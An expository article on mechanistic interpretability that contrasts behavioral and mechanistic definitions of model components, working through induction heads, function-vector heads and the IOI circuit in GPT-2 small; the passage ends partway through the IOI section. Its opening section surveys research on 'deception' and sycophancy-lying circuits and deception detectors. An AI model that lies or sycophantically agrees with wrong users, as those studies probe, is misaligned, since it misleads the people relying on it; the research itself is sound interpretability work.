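# When Behavioral Tests and Mechanistic Definitions of a Model Component Disagree

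## What it means to name a part of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the network's billions of parameters automatically, so nobody writes down what any given part is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out after training. They pick out components, meaning any parts they can measure or alter separately, and give them labels that ascribe a job, such as "induction head", "name mover" or "deception feature". A circuit is a set of connected components that seem to carry out a task together.

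Suppose a researcher announces that a certain model contains a deception circuit. At least three quite different findings could stand behind the announcement.

A component's name could describe how it scored on a test. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) describes a "sycophancy-lying circuit". Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Pandey first ranked each model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, by how much their output differed between true and false statements. The second ranking came from comparing prompts in which the user held a wrong opinion with prompts in which the user held a correct one. Heads near the top of both lists then had to pass further checks, some of them causal. Pandey uses "lying" to mean a signal that separates true from false statements, and says the term is not meant to suggest that the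 model knows or intends anything.

The announcement could also report what happened when the researcher removed part of the model. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to give false answers to questions it could answer correctly. They then searched for the attention heads whose removal most reduced the lying. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced false answers to roughly its ordinary error rate.

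Most people who hear the phrase probably imagine not either of these but an algorithm, with steps inside the model that work out what the user would come to believe and select a false statement for that reason. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, similarly defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective.

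None of the three findings implies the others. A model that never lies may still have to distinguish true statements from false ones, and it would then contain heads that respond differently to the two. Removing a head might stop a model from lying only because that head carried the word "lie" from the instruction to the place where the model forms its answer. It would be odd to call that head a deception circuit, even though it would do well on the removal test.

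### The parts

Most of the work on language models concerns transformers, the standard architecture, and much of its vocabulary comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. At the top of the stack it equals

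x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … 

where x₀ is the token's starting vector, a₁ is what the attention heads of the first layer added, and m₁ is what the first layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) added, an MLP being a block of neurons that works on one position in the text at a time. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts this total into the output scores, or logits.

The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can ask what any one term contributed to it. But the stream only holds what the layers write, and any later layer may read it, so a component's function depends partly on what other components do with its output.

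An attention head looks at positions in the text and copies information from them. For each position i, it computes a set of weights Aᵢⱼ over the positions j up to and including i. It then adds the weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ to the stream at position i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j and the matrix W determines what information the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that looking and copying are separable. One can record the weights in one run, hold them fixed in a second, and study the copying by itself. A label based on where a head looks therefore describes at most half of the head, since two heads that look at the same word may copy different information about it. In later layers, where a head looks can also depend on what earlier heads wrote, so it may need another part of the network to perform its function.

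The architecture defines a model's heads and neurons, but each of them may do more than one job. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads do too. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Each concept would then correspond to a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a component produces on a given input) and would involve many neurons. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

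The usual tool for finding features without deciding beforehand what to look for is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network trained alongside the model. Its first layer turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its second layer rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction, and a person or another model labels the entry, often by reading the texts on which it is most active. The rebuilt vector only approximates the original. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4's activations were replaced with those rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries. With this replacement, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A list of labelled features therefore describes an approximation of the network and omits some of what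 the network does.

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. The same doubt applies to features. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers a feature that is active whenever a model deceives, and allows that it could be causally important or merely a side product of the deception.

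### Measuring what a part does to the output

The final vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so one can estimate a component's effect with little compute by passing its contribution through the unembedding and seeing which tokens' scores it raises. This measures the component's direct effect on the output scores and ignores everything that later layers do in response.

To include those responses, one has to alter the component and let the rest of the network run. Ablation replaces the component's output with something uninformative. The simplest replacement is zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning in the network. According to the paper on *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score a language model's answers, zeroing also puts a network outside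 its normal range by construction. If performance then collapses, the cause may be the abnormal value as much as the loss of the component. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on some other input, which is at least a value it really produces.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares each layer's direct contribution to the favored answer's score with the effect of ablating that layer, using a 7-billion-parameter model and prompts that called for factual recall. For most prompts and layers, ablation showed the smaller effect, even though it removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later components that relied on it. Ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to increase its contribution, and MLP layers that had been lowering the favored answer's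 score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. A component can therefore contribute a lot in the intact model and look nearly dispensable under ablation. Neither measurement is mistaken, but someone who names components by their "importance" has to say which one they mean.

Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component has something to do with the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. The results always concern the difference between the two prompts, which the researcher chooses. Components that handle English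 grammar do not show up here, because the grammar is the same in both prompts. If the saved activations had come from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the researcher would have found the components that track the language.

The researcher also chooses which way to copy activations. Copying them from an altered prompt into a normal run, called noising, tests whether a component is necessary for the behavior. Copying them from the normal run into the altered one, called denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can identify different components. Suppose component C produces the right output only if components A and B are both right. Noising any of the three spoils the output, so noising identifies the whole circuit. Denoising identifies only C, because repairing A or B alone leaves the other wrong.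 If C instead needs only one of the two to be right, denoising identifies all three components, while noising A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still right.

Path patching limits the intervention to a single connection, so a change in component A reaches only component B. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish two arrangements that should have different labels: one in which A affects the output through B, and one in which A affects the output directly and B only strengthens or weakens the signal.

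### Behavioral and mechanistic definitions

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes behavioral definitions, which identify things by what an observer can see them do, from mechanistic definitions, which identify them by how they do it. Chan's example is fire. Behaviorally, fire is the hot orange stuff that cooks food and appears when one applies enough heat to wood or paper. An early mechanistic definition held that fire is the escape of phlogiston, a substance supposed to reside in everything that burns. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so that definition referred to nothing, while people who relied on the behavioral definition kept identifying fires without trouble.

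Behavioral definitions are attractive mainly because they are easier to check and still work when nobody understands the cause. They are also the right choice when the behavior is what matters. An AI system that seizes power from people has done so whatever goes on inside it, and a definition that required a particular internal structure could distract from what the system did.

A correct mechanistic definition supports stronger predictions than a behavioral one. Someone who knows that burning is oxidation can predict that metals gain weight when they burn, which heat and orange light alone would not suggest. Likewise, someone who knows how a head computes its output can predict something about how it will act on unfamiliar text, or what will happen if it is ablated. A good score on familiar text supports much weaker predictions, because components that work in different ways can get the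 same score. Induction heads, which have definitions of both kinds, are the standard example. But mechanistic definitions are hard to verify, and people can be confident in one that is wrong, as they were with phlogiston.

A behavioral definition of a network component can rest on two kinds of test. A response test records what the component does on chosen inputs, without altering it. Probes, lists of the texts that most strongly activate a feature, direct effects on the output scores, and Pandey's initial ranking of heads are all response tests. An intervention test, such as ablation or patching, alters the component and records how the model's output changes. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between explaining what activates a component and explaining the downstream effects of its activation, and they would prefer a description to include both.

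A definition based on ablation is behavioral, even though ablation means intervening inside the model. "The heads whose removal stops the lying" doesn't specify how those heads contribute to a lie, and any head with that effect qualifies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar point, that changing a behavior by intervention supports a far weaker claim than identifying its mechanism. Intervention tests can still be evidence for a mechanistic claim, since a researcher who patches one path after another may end up with a good account of the steps that produce the behavior. A definition is mechanistic if applying its label means claiming that the component carries out those steps, so the label would be false of a component that got the same results by other means.

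The word "behavioral" is ambiguous because it has a second, probably more common sense. Barez and colleagues use it for methods that treat the whole model as a black box and compare inputs with outputs. No ablation is behavioral in that sense. Pandey calls the definition of lying as a true-versus-false signal "mechanistic", presumably because the signal is internal, but it is a definition by response under Chan's criterion. What a component does on given inputs is separate from what the whole model outputs, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about the other.

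Shkolnikov's thought experiment shows that behavior can be a poor guide to mechanism. A system flips two fair coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system announces that it will make the trade and will not admit it. Judged by output alone, that is deception. But the coins are independent, and nothing in the system selects the concealment for its effect on anyone. Weighting the coins would make the deceptive-looking result more frequent without changing this. Someone who looked for a deception circuit in this system would not find one, even though the behavior is real.

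Whether the label is wrong in such a case depends on what labels mean, and philosophers have worked out several answers. Operationalists hold that a label means only the outcome of a stated test. Functionalists hold that it means a causal role, defined by what brings a state about, what the state causes, and how it relates to other states. Realists hold that it names a structure that either exists in the network or doesn't, regardless of the result of any one test.

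## Induction heads, defined by mechanism and by test score

"Induction head" has two definitions in regular use. Elhage and colleagues coined the term in 2021 for a kind of attention head that they had reverse-engineered in a transformer with two layers and no MLPs. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for the same kind of head in models of up to 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). They could not repeat the original analysis at that size, so they defined induction heads by a test instead. The two definitions agree well on the small models where the work began, but researchers mostly have only the test for larger models.

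### The two-head mechanism

Induction heads help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If token B once followed token A, and A now appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. For example, some models split the name "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared once in a story and the model has now read as far as "Mrs. D urs", an induction head raises the score of "ley", the correct next token.

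A head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position i and a key at every position j up to i. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, exponentiates the results and scales them to add up to 1, which gives the attention weights Aᵢⱼ. At the second "urs", the head should attend to the first "ley", because the first "urs" came just before it. But in the first layer, the key at "ley" is computed from that token alone, which carries no information about what preceded it.

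A two-layer model gets around this in three steps.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer looks one position back and writes what it finds into the stream. At the first "ley", the stream now holds the token itself and also the information that "urs" preceded it.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, builds its query at the second "urs" from the token "urs". It builds its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "ley" therefore encodes "urs", the two match, and the head attends to "ley".
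3. The induction head copies the token "ley" from that position and adds a vector to the stream that raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

In symbols, let e(t) be the vector for token t. The attention score from position i to position j is then approximately

e(tᵢ)ᵀ M e(tⱼ₋₁)

where the matrix M combines weights from both heads. The index is j−1 because the key at j describes the token before j. If M returns a high value when its two tokens are the same and a low value otherwise, the head attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A second matrix handles the copying, and it has to turn each token into a higher score for that same token. Matrices of this sort have mostly positive eigenvalues, roughly because they send vectors back in the direction they came from. Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues, and their induction heads were at the positive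 extreme on both matrices. This check needs only the weights, so it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test sentences.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" presents the two-head arrangement as the minimal way to build an induction head and allows for others. Some heads match longer stretches of text. A model that keeps position information in its residual stream can also use an algorithm based on arithmetic with positions. A bug had affected one of the paper's diagrams, and the version corrected after publication showed that two of the induction heads in the paper's own model also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

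It is also unclear whether the mechanism needs two heads. Olsson and colleagues built models in which every key automatically mixes in the key from one position back. One-layer models normally cannot form induction heads and gain little from text far back in the context, but with the mixed keys they did gain from it. These models need no previous-token head because the architecture already supplies the previous token's information. A definition that required the two-head circuit would imply that these models have no induction heads, which seems too strict. The important part is probably that the key carries the previous token, however it got there.

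### The test scores

Olsson and colleagues admitted that the earlier paper had been vague about the exact definition. It had found a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and named the heads in that cluster. Since analyzing weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs, they now defined an induction head as any head that does two things when the input is a sequence of random tokens, repeated:

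- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- Copying: the head raises the output score of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random so that only the repetition helps predict the next one. On ordinary text, a head could attend to the right word merely because that word is a plausible continuation.

The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token to the tokens just after its earlier occurrences, measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. The copying score is based on a head's direct effect on the output scores. It counts only the increases above the mean and measures the share of their total that goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that the head raises only that token's output score.

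In small attention-only models, both scores correlate well with the eigenvalue measures, so the test is good evidence for the mechanism in those models. The scores form a continuum, although a subset of heads clearly stands out. They are also sensitive to details of the test. Olsson and colleagues report that they forgot to put a start-of-sequence token before the copying test, and that some heads that matched prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores without it.

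Later work has often kept only the first half of the test. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a sequence of 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀ followed by its repetition r′₁ … r′₅₀, and defined the induction score of a head a as

S(a, r) = Σᵢ₌₁⁵⁰ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention weight from a token in the second copy to the token that came next in the first copy. They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and divided by the total attention, which puts the score between 0 and 1. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same formula with a sequence of 1,000 common tokens. Copying does not enter into either.

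*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends the omission by citing an earlier experiment in which researchers pruned heads one after another, starting with the lowest copying scores. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. If nearly every head copies a little, a copying score doesn't separate induction heads from the rest very well.

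That argument is reasonable for sorting heads, but it means the label now covers only where a head attends. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one head that copies repeated text verbatim, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. They found another that helps translate between English, French and German. As the model processes a sentence, this head attends to the word that should come next in an earlier version of the sentence in another language. Its copying score is only 0.20, but its prefix-matching score is 0.85, so it ranks above the first head as an induction head if prefix matching is the only test.

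### Two heads with the same score

Heads with different mechanisms can get identical test scores. In a constructed example, two heads copy in the same way and differ only in how they match. The one-token head gives a position an attention score of 10 if the token before it is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. The two-token head does the same but adds another 10 if the token before that also matches the token before the current one. Both heads then exponentiate these attention scores and scale them to add up to 1, as attention heads do.

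The test sequence is 50 different random tokens, repeated once. Every token in the second copy has exactly one earlier occurrence, so there is only one right position to attend to. At the last token, the one-token head gives that position a weight of e¹⁰, about 22,026, and each of the other 99 positions a weight of 1. Its attention to the right position is therefore 0.996, and slightly higher at earlier tokens in the second copy. The two-token head's attention is above 0.999 at every token in the second copy except the first, where the preceding token differs from what it was the first time. Only one token matches there, but attention is still 0.998. Rounded to two decimals, both heads have an induction score of 1.00.

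Then give both heads a text of the form

X A B … Y A C … X A

for example "Anna Smith sings … Ben Smith paints … Anna Smith". The one-token head finds two positions that follow "Smith" and splits its attention evenly, so it raises "sings" and "paints" by the same amount. The two-token head gives "sings" a score of 20 and "paints" a score of 10, which makes the weight on "sings" about 22,000 times larger. If the text ended in "Ben Smith", the two-token head would switch to "paints" and the one-token head would do exactly what it did before.

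Ablating either head on the random tokens wouldn't distinguish them, because they write nearly the same output to the residual stream there. But someone who knew the wiring could have predicted the difference. The two-token head's keys have to carry two earlier tokens, and its query has to carry the token before the current one, so it depends on earlier heads in a way the one-token head does not. This doesn't show on random tokens because matching a single token is already enough to find the right position.

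Real heads do some of both. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replicated the work on two-layer models and published the results as a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis replaced an induction head's attention with an idealized pattern that attends only to exact one-token matches, or to the first token if there are none. This preserved about 65% of the head's contribution to the model's predictions. Adding two-token matches preserved another 10%.

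The ambiguity the example relies on is common in ordinary text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that tokens like "the", "San" and "New" have many possible successors even within one document, and studies induction heads whose attention adapts to this. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

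### What the score leaves out

Variengien, an interpretability researcher, wrote *Some common confusion about induction heads* because many people did not seem to know that there were two definitions. According to Variengien, people usually introduce induction heads by explaining the mechanism in a toy model, a two-head circuit, and then saying that induction heads may account for most of what large models learn from context. But that second claim is about heads that do well on the random-token test. Someone who hears both claims together may well conclude that researchers know how these heads work in large models, which Variengien thinks is false.

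The two-head account is incomplete even in toy models. The evidence comes from causal scrubbing, a method for testing a hypothesis about a mechanism. The researcher replaces all the activations that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis with activations from some other text, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not drop.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, on tokens for which induction is especially useful. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. Running these two heads on unrelated text raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then asked how much of this 0.053 increase they could undo while letting the two heads use only the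 inputs they need under the standard account.

Together, the three claims recovered 35%. Tested separately, the claim that the head copies only the original token recovered 90%, the claim that its keys depend only on the previous token recovered 79%, and the claim that its query depends only on the current token recovered 51%. The total rose to 62% when the team let the induction heads use the average effect of all the first-layer heads at the current and previous positions, and to 76% when it also let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens. Some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, and treating them as if they attended to the current token itself raised the total to 86%.

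These percentages leave the mechanistic label open to debate. Variengien was unsure whether the standard account is mostly true with details missing or only a small part of what happens. Some of the shortfall looks like a missing detail. If first-layer heads transform the vector for "urs" in a predictable way before the induction head reads it, the head may still be matching "urs" with "urs" in a different encoding. The improvement from using the last three tokens is more serious, because a head that uses longer prefixes follows a different rule, as in the worked example. The 35% can also be compared loosely with the 65% from Scherlis's replication, though the models and texts may differ. Scherlis tested whether the head attends where the simple rule predicts, while causal scrubbing tested whether it does so by the simple mechanism, which should be harder to pass.

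Variengien's other evidence concerns GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model in which researchers had earlier described a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Four heads from that circuit, 9.6, 9.9, 5.5 and 6.9 (the layer comes first, then the head), are in the model's top 10% on both prefix matching and copying, so all four count as induction heads by the test. But they do different jobs in the circuit. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are name movers, which copy the right name to the output. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 mainly influence where the name movers look, by passing information through intermediate heads.

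To explain this, Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated things on natural text and fall back on induction when the input is random, where nothing else is useful. A high score would then show how a head behaves when the input lacks the structure it normally uses.

The test can also miss heads. In reply to a commenter, Variengien described an experiment in GPT-2 small that replaced the distant part of the text for one head at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on distant context despite low induction scores. Nobody knew what these heads were doing, though they might perform a form of induction that needs real words, or something else.

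Variengien holds that any head with the mechanism passes the test, but that a head can pass the test without having the mechanism. The worked example and the IOI heads support the second claim. The first seems right for a head that can match and copy any token. But Olsson and colleagues allow that some induction heads may specialize in certain kinds of tokens, and a head that ran the two-head algorithm only on surnames, say, would probably score low on random tokens. So the first claim holds for the idealized mechanism but perhaps not for every real head that uses it.

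*Case Study*, a page on the website Mechanistic Validity, is far more favorable. It applies a validity checklist and rates induction heads as the strongest mechanistic claim in the field. It also says the criteria for identifying them are precise enough that independent researchers reliably find the same heads. Those criteria are a high copying score, the characteristic attention pattern on repeated text, and composition with an earlier previous-token head.

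This is mostly fair for two-layer attention-only models, where the page credits induction heads with about 95% of the model's improvement from context. But the induction score that Yin and Steinhardt use doesn't check for composition with a previous-token head, which is a mechanistic criterion. The score is reproducible, since researchers who compute it on the same model will find the same heads, but this doesn't show what it measures. The page also describes the scores as bimodal, with a natural threshold between induction heads and the rest, whereas Olsson and colleagues report a continuum that is less sharply divided in full-size models than in small ones. Finally, the page says that the mechanism has exactly two components and no redundancy, which is hard to reconcile with the causal scrubbing results.

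Larger models fit that description even less well. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified, in each of several models, the five heads with the most induction-like attention on repeated random tokens. Ablating them removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain from the repetition, depending on the model. The response test and the intervention test can therefore disagree even on the task that defines the heads. In some models the five top-scoring heads hardly matter for repeating random tokens, presumably because many other heads contribute too. Barez and colleagues likewise say that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs, though they think its core principle of retrieving tokens by matching repeated sequences survives. That may well be true, but this principle describes a family of mechanisms rather than a particular one.

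### Function-vector heads

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from the idea that they explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. They ran no ablations on their large models, and described the evidence for those models as correlational.

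In-context learning has two common measures. Few-shot accuracy is how often the model answers correctly when the prompt gives several examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, followed by a new country. The other measure, which Yin and Steinhardt call token-loss difference, is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. A large value means that the model predicts much better once it has read more. Olsson and colleagues knew of both measures and chose the second because they considered it more general.

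Meanwhile, two other groups had found heads that seemed to matter for few-shot tasks in a different way. Taken together, the outputs of these heads form a function vector, a compact representation of the task. Adding the vector for "country to capital" to the model's activations can make the model perform that task with no useful examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt identify function-vector heads, or FV heads, with the following score. They record a head's average output ā over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, which gives corrupted prompts p̃ from which the model can no longer learn the task, and substitute ā for the head's output:

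FV score = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here f(…)[y] is the model's output for the correct answer y. The score is high if this one head's usual output helps restore the correct answer.

The induction score is a response test, and the FV score is an intervention test. Both definitions are behavioral, although Yin and Steinhardt describe two mechanisms. A head with a high FV score carries useful information about the task, which it could have obtained by a form of induction.

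They computed both scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. In seven of the 12, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. FV heads also tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

The absence of overlap is less striking given that each set contains only 2% of a model's heads. That is one head in the smallest Pythia model, which has 48, and about 20 in a model with 1,024. Two random sets of that size would share only 2% of their members on average. Yin and Steinhardt also found that the scores are related. In most models, FV heads score around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads score about as high for FV. A typical FV head therefore behaves much more like an induction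 head than a random head does, but falls short of the cutoff.

This correlation makes it hard to tell which kind of head is responsible for a given effect. Yin and Steinhardt first mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, ranked by either induction score or FV score. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, keeping the tasks used to find FV heads separate from those used for evaluation. Ablating FV heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. But ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, which agrees with earlier studies that credited induction heads with few-shot learning.

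They then repeated the ablations with an exclusion rule. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score, and when ablating FV heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining FV heads still hurt it a lot. So the earlier damage from ablating induction heads seems to have come mostly from heads that scored well on both tests.

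Token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating FV heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than ablating random heads. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusions differ from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure. They also note that much of the earlier work used small models, and in their own smallest model the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

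So "induction heads drive in-context learning" can be true or false of the same model depending on which behavior "in-context learning" refers to. Induction scores don't reveal this, because they are about as high in large models as in small ones, even though the effect of removing high-scoring heads on few-shot accuracy falls to almost nothing in large models. The exclusion procedure also involves a choice about labels, since a head that is strong on both tests counts as neither kind during the ablations. Someone who thinks such a head does its few-shot work by induction could object that the procedure removes the best evidence for induction heads before looking for it. But that objection can't explain why FV heads with modest induction scores matter so much.

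### Heads that change type during training

Pythia's developers released copies of the models from many points in training, so Yin and Steinhardt could follow individual heads over time. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong FV heads started with induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

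They offer two conjectures. Induction heads may be an early version of FV heads, with training replacing the simple method of induction with a better one in some heads. This fits the timing and one-way direction of the change, but it doesn't explain the FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. Alternatively, FV heads may combine induction with something else. The induction score would then fall because the head's attention serves several purposes, even though the head still does induction. But FV heads with low induction scores are important for few-shot accuracy, which would be surprising if induction were an essential part of what they do.

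The conjectures differ on whether a mechanism remains after the behavior that revealed it has faded. The induction score can't settle this, so someone would have to trace the inputs to these heads at several points in training, as Redwood Research did for its two-layer model. Until then, the label "induction head" applies to a head at a particular training step.

Other researchers have since found more borderline types of head. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that see addition examples whose answers are all one too high and learn to add one to the next answer. Path patching suggested a circuit much like the induction circuit, except that the later heads write the function "+1" into the residual stream where an induction head would write a token. These function induction heads are a separate set from the FV heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* divides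 induction heads themselves into two groups by patching a head's output into a new text and checking which tokens become more likely. If only the next token of the copied word becomes more likely, the head is copying tokens. If the word's later tokens also become more likely, the head probably carries the whole word, and the paper calls it a concept induction head.

### Later replications

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in models of about 3 billion parameters. Ablating FV heads again hurt few-shot performance more, and ablating induction heads again hurt token-loss difference more. The study compared an ordinary model with one that had started training with few layers and grown by duplicating them, and another that applied the same block of layers several times in a row. The grown and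 looped models relied on high-scoring induction heads more than the ordinary model did, for few-shot tasks as well as for predicting later tokens. How much induction heads matter for few-shot learning thus depends partly on how the model's layers were built. In the grown model, many strong induction heads descended from heads that had already behaved as induction heads before the duplication.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, defend the older view that induction heads underlie in-context learning. They estimated which training examples contributed most to the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. Retraining the models without those examples delayed or suppressed the induction heads, and retraining with extra copies made the heads form sooner. In-context learning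 changed in the same direction each time. Removing or duplicating random examples had no such effect.

They call this direct causal evidence for the link. The result does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who found the two kinds of head about equally important in their smallest model. But repetitive text could also teach a model other ways to use its context besides induction heads. The induction heads and the ability would then rise and fall together even if other heads were responsible for much of the ability. Ruling this out would require changing the induction heads without changing the training data.

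## How the choice of intervention changes a circuit and its labels

A head's induction score can disagree with the effect of ablating it. Intervention tests can also disagree with each other, and the best-documented case is a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022).

### Detect, inhibit, copy

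In a typical IOI sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to name the recipient. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated one. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher score in 99.3% of sentences.

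The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Sixteen of them carry out three steps.

1. Detect the duplicate. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Four induction heads supply the same information by attending to the word after the first "John", which they find with the help of two previous-token heads.
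2. Inhibit it. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information and write it into the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
3. Copy the other name. Three name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

The other ten heads are two negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name, and eight backup name movers.

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they path-patched its direct connection to the output, using activations from a sentence with three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, and they called these heads name movers. Then they looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, and continued this way back to the input.

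Some of the labels are supported by evidence other than patching. To check the name movers, the researchers multiplied the vector for a name by the matrix that determines what the head copies. The name was among the five tokens whose scores rose most more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *Case Study* calls "name mover" one of the few labels with structural support.

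The evidence for the inhibition step is also fairly detailed. The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself, its position, or both. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which one signal or both pointed to the wrong name. The logit difference was then approximately

2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and T does the same for the name signal. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. With both signals inverted, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

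The label "S-inhibition" is still easy to misread. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints GPT-5's description of the circuit, in which these heads suppress the subject's own score. In the original account, they only change where the name mover heads attend.

The researchers tested how much of the behavior the circuit covers by mean-ablating every head outside it. They took the averages from sentences that have the same grammar but use three unrelated names, with none repeated. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so its faithfulness was 87%. All the MLPs stayed in place during this test. The model cannot do the task without any MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not sufficient by themselves.

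### Are the backup name movers in the circuit?

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by 5%, though they had expected the behavior to collapse. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers named eight of them backup name movers. These were the heads that affected the logit difference by more than 2% after the ablation and did not already belong to another group. The researchers describe this cutoff as arbitrary.

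These heads do different things in the intact model. Four behave much like name movers. Two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favors the subject, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers scores. The label describes what the eight have in common after the ablation.

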